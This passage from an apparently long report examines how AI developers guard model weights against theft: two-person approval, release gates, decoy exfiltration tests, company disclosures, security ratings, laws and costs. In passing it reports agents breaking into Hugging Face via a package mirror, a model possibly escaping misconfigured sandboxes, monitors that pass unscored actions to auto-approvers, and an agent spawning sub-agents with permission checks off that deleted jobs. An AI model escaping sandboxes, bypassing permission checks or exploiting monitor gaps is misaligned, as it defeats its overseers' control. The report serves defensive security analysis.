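One person may be able to undo all these controls by lowering a classification label or editing a policy. NIST's control AC-3(2), which the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* adopts, requires two authorised people to approve any action on a list that the organisation sets.

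On a compute platform, the actions that require a colleague's approval should probably include lowering the classification label on model weights, changing the key policy and raising the classification level an environment is approved to handle. Ordinary jobs should not require it, because a colleague who has to approve dozens of them a day may soon approve nearly everything, as users of Anthropic's coding agent did.

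For operations on weights, the SL5 draft requires at least one of the two people to have its highest staff clearance. It suggests enforcing the two-person rule through software or by splitting a cryptographic secret between them. A split secret is stronger because an administrator might bypass an approval form but could not supply the missing half. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder.

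The platform should also show the second approver its own record of the size, label and destination, since the requester's description could be false.

NIST warns organisations to consider the risks of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response. A simple solution is to require two people to grant access but only one to take it away. Anyone on duty could then stop a suspicious job at night without waking a colleague.

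### The release gate

On a platform with a release gate, a job writes its output to a holding area inside the cluster. A separate program with its own service account copies approved files out, and the job has no permission to copy them out. Logs must also go through the gate, because a log that streams straight to a laptop bypasses the holding area.

Trusted research environments, such as the Alan Turing Institute's data safe havens, rely on people to check output before it leaves. A reviewer of medical statistics should look for rows that describe only one or two patients, because someone who knows those patients might recognise them. The reviewer should also consider earlier releases. If one table gives the average age of 100 patients and the next gives the average for the same group minus one person, anyone with both tables can calculate that person's age.

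AI jobs have a similar problem, since a thief could split a secret across many small files that each look harmless. A gate should therefore check each file and also keep running totals for each person, project and model.

Programs can check output with a fixed format, such as a table of scores, and pass anything unusual to a person. NIST's AC-4(9) provides for human review where a fully automatic decision isn't possible. The SL5 draft applies this control to incoming data, requiring review when the screening software raises a flag, encounters an ambiguous case or fails. The same rule would suit outgoing files.

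When one of the monitors that METR uses in Hawk cannot score an agent's action, it passes the action to the next approver in the chain. A human approver would hold the action for review, but an automatic approver set to approve would let it run. To avoid this risk, a release gate should keep inside any file that its software cannot assess.

Hawk protects results by limiting who may read them. Its download links expire after 15 minutes or an hour, depending on the type, but until then a link works for anyone who has it. This is sensible for researchers who need full transcripts, but it cannot control what a permitted reader does with a file after downloading it.

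Sensitive output can also end up in the wrong place inside an organisation. In May 2026, a flaw in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to read unpublished results in a database. The database was meant to hold only results from public models, but it also contained some from private models. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that attackers had exploited it. If the database had compared labels whenever a program added data, it could have rejected the private results.

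### Exfiltration tests

NIST's SC-7(10) also requires organisations to run exfiltration tests, at an interval of their choice. The SL5 draft does not set the interval either.

A tester can use a decoy, such as a file of random numbers with the size and label of real weights, so that nothing valuable leaves if a control fails. The tests below cover the main steps of the procedure.

| Attempt with the decoy | Expected result |
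|---|---|
| Submit a job that reads it to the rented cluster | The platform refuses before the cluster receives any data |
| Open it from a job that did not declare it | The storage service refuses and raises an alert |
| Save it to an outside bucket that the testers own | The ownership rule blocks the upload |
| Request its key from a retired version of the loader | The key service refuses |
| Leave it in a job's output folder as a checkpoint | The release gate holds it |
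| Send it out slowly among permitted results | The egress cap delays it and the security team notices |

The tests should cover the services that jobs are allowed to use, since one of them may offer a way out, as OpenAI's package mirror did. Testers also need to repeat the tests after each change to the platform. METR took its vulnerable transcript viewer offline early in the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

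A slow test using decoy transfers can help estimate the daily chance of detecting a theft. A defender needs a daily chance of roughly 0.8% against a year-long theft. At that rate, a single decoy transfer would run for an average of 125 days (1 ÷ 0.008) before anyone noticed it, so a one-afternoon test would reveal almost nothing about the detection rate.

Testers could instead run 25 slow transfers at once for 30 days. If the security team had a 0.8% chance of noticing each transfer on any given day, it should notice about five of them and would have only about a 0.2% chance of missing all 25. Missing them all would be strong evidence that the real daily chance is below 0.8%. Catching several would be weaker evidence of good detection, because 25 simultaneous transfers may attract more attention than one thief would. The security team should not know the dates in advance, since people who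 expect a test are likely to watch more closely.

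## Who uses these controls, what rules require and what they cost

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they block outbound traffic by default and limit access to model weights. Outsiders have checked little of this, and the laws and codes that apply to AI developers mostly let the companies choose their own controls. Some of the burden on companies is public. In 2026, Anthropic moved more than 250 staff to security and related work and delayed its next model.

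### What developers say they have in place

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Risk Report* (2026), released in February, lists ten controls on model weights. Three restrict where data can go by capping outgoing bandwidth, keeping weights out of storage beyond the company's perimeter, and separating networks of different sensitivity. Others require a second employee to approve access to weights, allow only approved devices to log in to the systems that hold them, and make holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour.

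Anthropic also tests some new infrastructure code automatically. If two machines are not supposed to exchange traffic, a test confirms that they can't. This should catch a loosened network rule much sooner than a periodic review would, but only for connections someone thought to test. The separated networks imply that Anthropic ranks its environments by sensitivity, but the list includes no check that compares each job's inputs with the environment where it will run.

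Anthropic introduced default deny on its clusters as part of a company-wide security effort that began in April 2026. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to weights, made internal services verify each other's identity, and retired some services that several systems had shared. Retiring shared services may matter as much as default deny, since OpenAI's package mirror was one.

By the end of November, Anthropic had also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. These secrets are small enough to be stolen despite almost any bandwidth cap.

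Anthropic is also replacing third-party software with its own, which Claude helps to write. This reduces the risk from poisoned libraries, but new code can have flaws too, as the proxy Anthropic built for Claude Cowork did.

OpenAI had a similar network policy a year before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* relays a 2025 Financial Times report that external connections from the company's computers needed approval. Babel's *FT*, a Ukrainian summary of the same report, adds that the policy was meant to protect model weights and that OpenAI kept much of its technology on isolated systems. OpenAI also restricted information by project, much like the need-to-know categories in Bell and LaPadula's model. Staff working on its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing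 it in shared offices.

In 2026, OpenAI's rules blocked direct connections from its research jobs, but the jobs could still reach the internet through the package mirror. A company can therefore describe its default-deny policy accurately and still have a serious gap. Outsiders need to know the policy's exceptions and what each permitted service can reach to judge it, but companies rarely publish these details.

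In 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security levels that rise with a model's capabilities, up to RAND's fourth level for models that could automate AI research. These are targets, so they don't show which controls Google's clusters actually have.

### What outsiders have checked

In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) repeated the ten controls and acknowledged that the company's sandboxes might sometimes be misconfigured in ways that would let an attacker as capable as its Mythos Preview model escape. The August risk report listed the controls again, with caveats on six of them redacted. Anthropic did not identify which six, according to a security blogger's reading of the report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), so readers cannot tell whether the egress cap has a known weakness.

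The redactions have a good reason, since a public list of weaknesses would help thieves, but they mean that only someone with inside access can judge the controls. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. The exercise did not test how well Anthropic protects its model weights.

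Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company, could fill some of this gap. Amodei, who leads Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had begun working with them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi praised the commitment but argued that AI companies were not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. This conflict between access and protection is probably hardest to resolve for weight security, since anyone who can inspect the controls closely is also a potential insider threat.

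### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below the third of RAND's five security levels. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

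Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither fully met the third level. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

Anthropic replied that defending against advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and cooperation between industry and government. OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies Protothema relayed. The report contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models, according to the Israeli ynet story *חשש בארה"ב*.

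The rating is consistent with Anthropic's own account. RAND's third level is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups, but Anthropic's protections for its more capable models do not cover "sophisticated insiders". The company defines these as insiders who have access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This exclusion would probably leave a company a little short of level three even if all its other controls were sound.

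RAND's levels also cover areas such as staff vetting and physical security, so a single rating does not show how good a company's egress restrictions are. A company with a tight bandwidth cap could still receive a low rating because of weak controls elsewhere.

In its August report, Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states, and gave three reasons why defending against them would get harder. Developers keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Blocking distillation also makes theft more attractive, because someone who can no longer copy a model through its answers has more reason to steal the weights.

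### Weights on a cloud provider's machines

In a 2025 LessWrong post, Habryka argued that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as the providers whose machines hold them. Anthropic was serving Claude from many Amazon and Google data centres and had just announced that Microsoft would host it too. All three providers have an interest in a competitor's model. Habryka argued that a corporate espionage team with a senior executive's backing could get physical access to a machine running Claude and extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own security policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage.

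Anthropic's network rules for its own jobs would not stop this kind of theft, because the provider controls the hardware and much of the network those jobs run on.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its protections in every cloud environment without exception, but said he could not discuss specific partnerships. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that a May 2025 change to the policy, which excluded sophisticated insiders from its scope, addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the policy did not cover the scenario and doubted that executives would approve such a theft while AI was at its current level.

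Habryka also thought an attempt unlikely, putting the chance that any of the three companies would make one within a year at about 6%. Much of the disagreement was over whether a provider's staff count as insiders. Habryka estimated that Anthropic's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threats it promised to withstand, when most readers would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the providers had authorised access to weights, and was unsure why the policy referred to access to systems instead. The February 2026 risk report kept that wording, so the policy remains ambiguous about a provider's staff.

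On the narrower technical question, another commenter pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that no employee, however senior, could read customers' data, and that the security company NCC Group had reviewed the design and found no gaps. Habryka answered that data centre hardware still could not withstand someone with unlimited physical access. Both claims may be true, since a server that allows no logins can still be vulnerable to someone who takes it apart.

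A developer can reduce its exposure by deciding separately which models each provider's data centre may hold. It might approve ordinary commercial models for all of them but keep unreleased weights to a few sites where it has inspected the physical security. Excluding a site leaves one fewer copy to protect, though customers in some regions may get slower service or have to wait for new models.

### What laws and voluntary codes require

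Three sets of rules have dealt directly with the security of model weights. Only the European code mentions anything close to an egress limit.

| Rule | Status | What it requires for weights | Egress limits | Data classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding; took effect in January 2026 | Large developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer | Not named | Not named |
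| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, security part | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Companies set a security goal and adopt listed measures or equivalents | Output rate limits, as an example | Not named |
| US AI diffusion rule | The government announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it | A licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models | Not its main concern | Not its main concern |

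SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A company could comply by publishing a security framework with no egress cap. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer follows its framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that promises an egress cap in its framework takes on some legal risk if the cap does not exist. The law's reporting duty is weak on theft, because a theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

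Anthropic responds to SB 53 in a compliance document separate from its risk reports. thezvi takes this as a sign that companies may write one account for the law and another that reflects what they really do. The risk reports contain details that the law does not require, so the separation is not necessarily evasive, but claims in the reports may be harder to enforce.

The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the code gives the details. Companies that sign the code agree to keep a secure register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. Such a register could have helped OpenAI when it was shutting down a model in July 2026. Signatories also agree to harden any interface through which software can reach the weights. The code lists limiting the output rate as one way to do this but sets no figure, so a limit that lets a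 whole model out in a week might still satisfy the wording.

The American export rule would have covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It dealt mainly with transfers that a company chose to make, and its licence requirement would not have stopped a thief. The US rules that require classification, such as NIST's impact ratings and ISOO's restrictions on AI systems, govern federal information, so they do not require an AI company to label its own research data.

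Amodei has proposed a stricter law. As Mathur describes it, companies would have to assess security risks before they trained a new frontier model or used one internally, and regulators could block either step if the risk was unacceptable. The law would bring internal research clusters under outside review, but its strength would depend on what the regulator considered adequate.

### What security cost in 2026

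During Anthropic's security effort in the spring, about 150 product engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also temporarily left model training, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If each of the 150 engineers spent two months on the effort, it took about 25 engineer-years. Only part of that time went towards protecting weights.

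In November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, after dozens had already switched. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted to improve both the protection of its weights and the model's alignment. The published figures do not separate the two, so security accounts for at most six weeks of the announced delay.

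In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic warned in the filing that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify the six-week delay because Anthropic supplied both the original date and the new one. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that Anthropic kept launching products. The company released one model in September and two more in November. Investors do not seem to have considered the delay a serious setback. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it made headlines, although index funds were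 also buying them that day.

OpenAI has also said that it accepted slower research in exchange for tighter controls after the Hugging Face incident. It cut off its research jobs' network access in July, which must have interrupted many projects unrelated to cybersecurity.

Individual researchers lose time in smaller amounts, for example while they wait for a package mirror to add a new library. Debugging slows down more, because programmers normally fix a faulty script by running it, reading the error and trying again. A bug that takes ten attempts to fix, at two minutes each, would take 20 minutes in an interactive session. If an admission check and a release gate for logs together add 15 minutes to each attempt, the same bug would take two hours and 50 minutes.

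The SL5 draft's limit on training across several sites may be the most burdensome restriction, because a developer that has already spread its chips over several data centres might be unable to use them together for its largest model.

### Whether the delay is worth it

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues for accepting such costs early. Secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months, so a company that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will not have the protection ready. Arnold also argues that publishing security plans, as Amodei proposed in 2025, is not enough for companies whose technology is a strategic national asset.

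A rough calculation shows how much protection a six-week delay has to buy. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a theft would wipe out the whole lead and a delay shortens it by six weeks. The delay breaks even if it reduces the chance of theft by:

6 weeks ÷ 26 weeks = 23 percentage points, for a six-month lead

6 weeks ÷ 52 weeks = 12 percentage points, for a 12-month lead

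That is a large reduction for one round of security work, particularly against states that Anthropic does not yet claim it can stop. But the calculation leaves out several benefits. Better clusters will also protect later models, some of the six weeks went to alignment, and a thief could use a stolen model to do harm unrelated to the lead. Counting these would lower the threshold, perhaps by a lot.

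A company that slows down alone also falls behind rivals that don't. Amodei therefore wants the law to require safeguards from everyone, and Neuberger likewise calls for requirements. Without such a law, the companies with the weakest security may gain an advantage until someone steals their models.

A comment under Habryka's post raised the possibility that weak security might be good for the world. A company that expects rivals to steal its model may hesitate to spend $100 billion on training it, and a government could use stolen weights to check whether a secretive company had built something dangerous. The commenter called such checks a terrible substitute for proper auditing. The idea also assumes that the thieves would be governments with defensive aims, but whoever stole a copy could use it for any purpose.

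### Workarounds

Strict controls may also lead staff to avoid them. There is little direct evidence about network rules, and the closest comes from how Anthropic's employees use coding agents. The company reported in February that most users let the agent change code and run simple commands without asking for approval. Approval requests had become so routine, and so rarely revealed anything malicious, that users paid little attention to the ones they did review.

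In a more serious case, which ai.rud.is takes from the August report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging that employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. The company has since added controls that would very probably have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

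The incident did not involve exfiltration, and the employee may not have known about the instructions. But it suggests that a shortcut, like an old exception to an egress allowlist, can stay in place long after people have forgotten why it was needed.

The strictest rules slow researchers down, which is a reason to apply them to as few jobs as possible. Anthropic's restricted clusters limit the rules in this way if they hold only the most sensitive models, since researchers working with public data can keep ordinary access elsewhere. Moving more research into similar clusters would protect more secrets but also put more people under the rules and increase requests for exceptions. Administrators could track how many exceptions staff request and how long they wait for an answer. If waits grow longer, hiring another reviewer or speeding up the package mirror may protect the weights better than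 adding another restriction.
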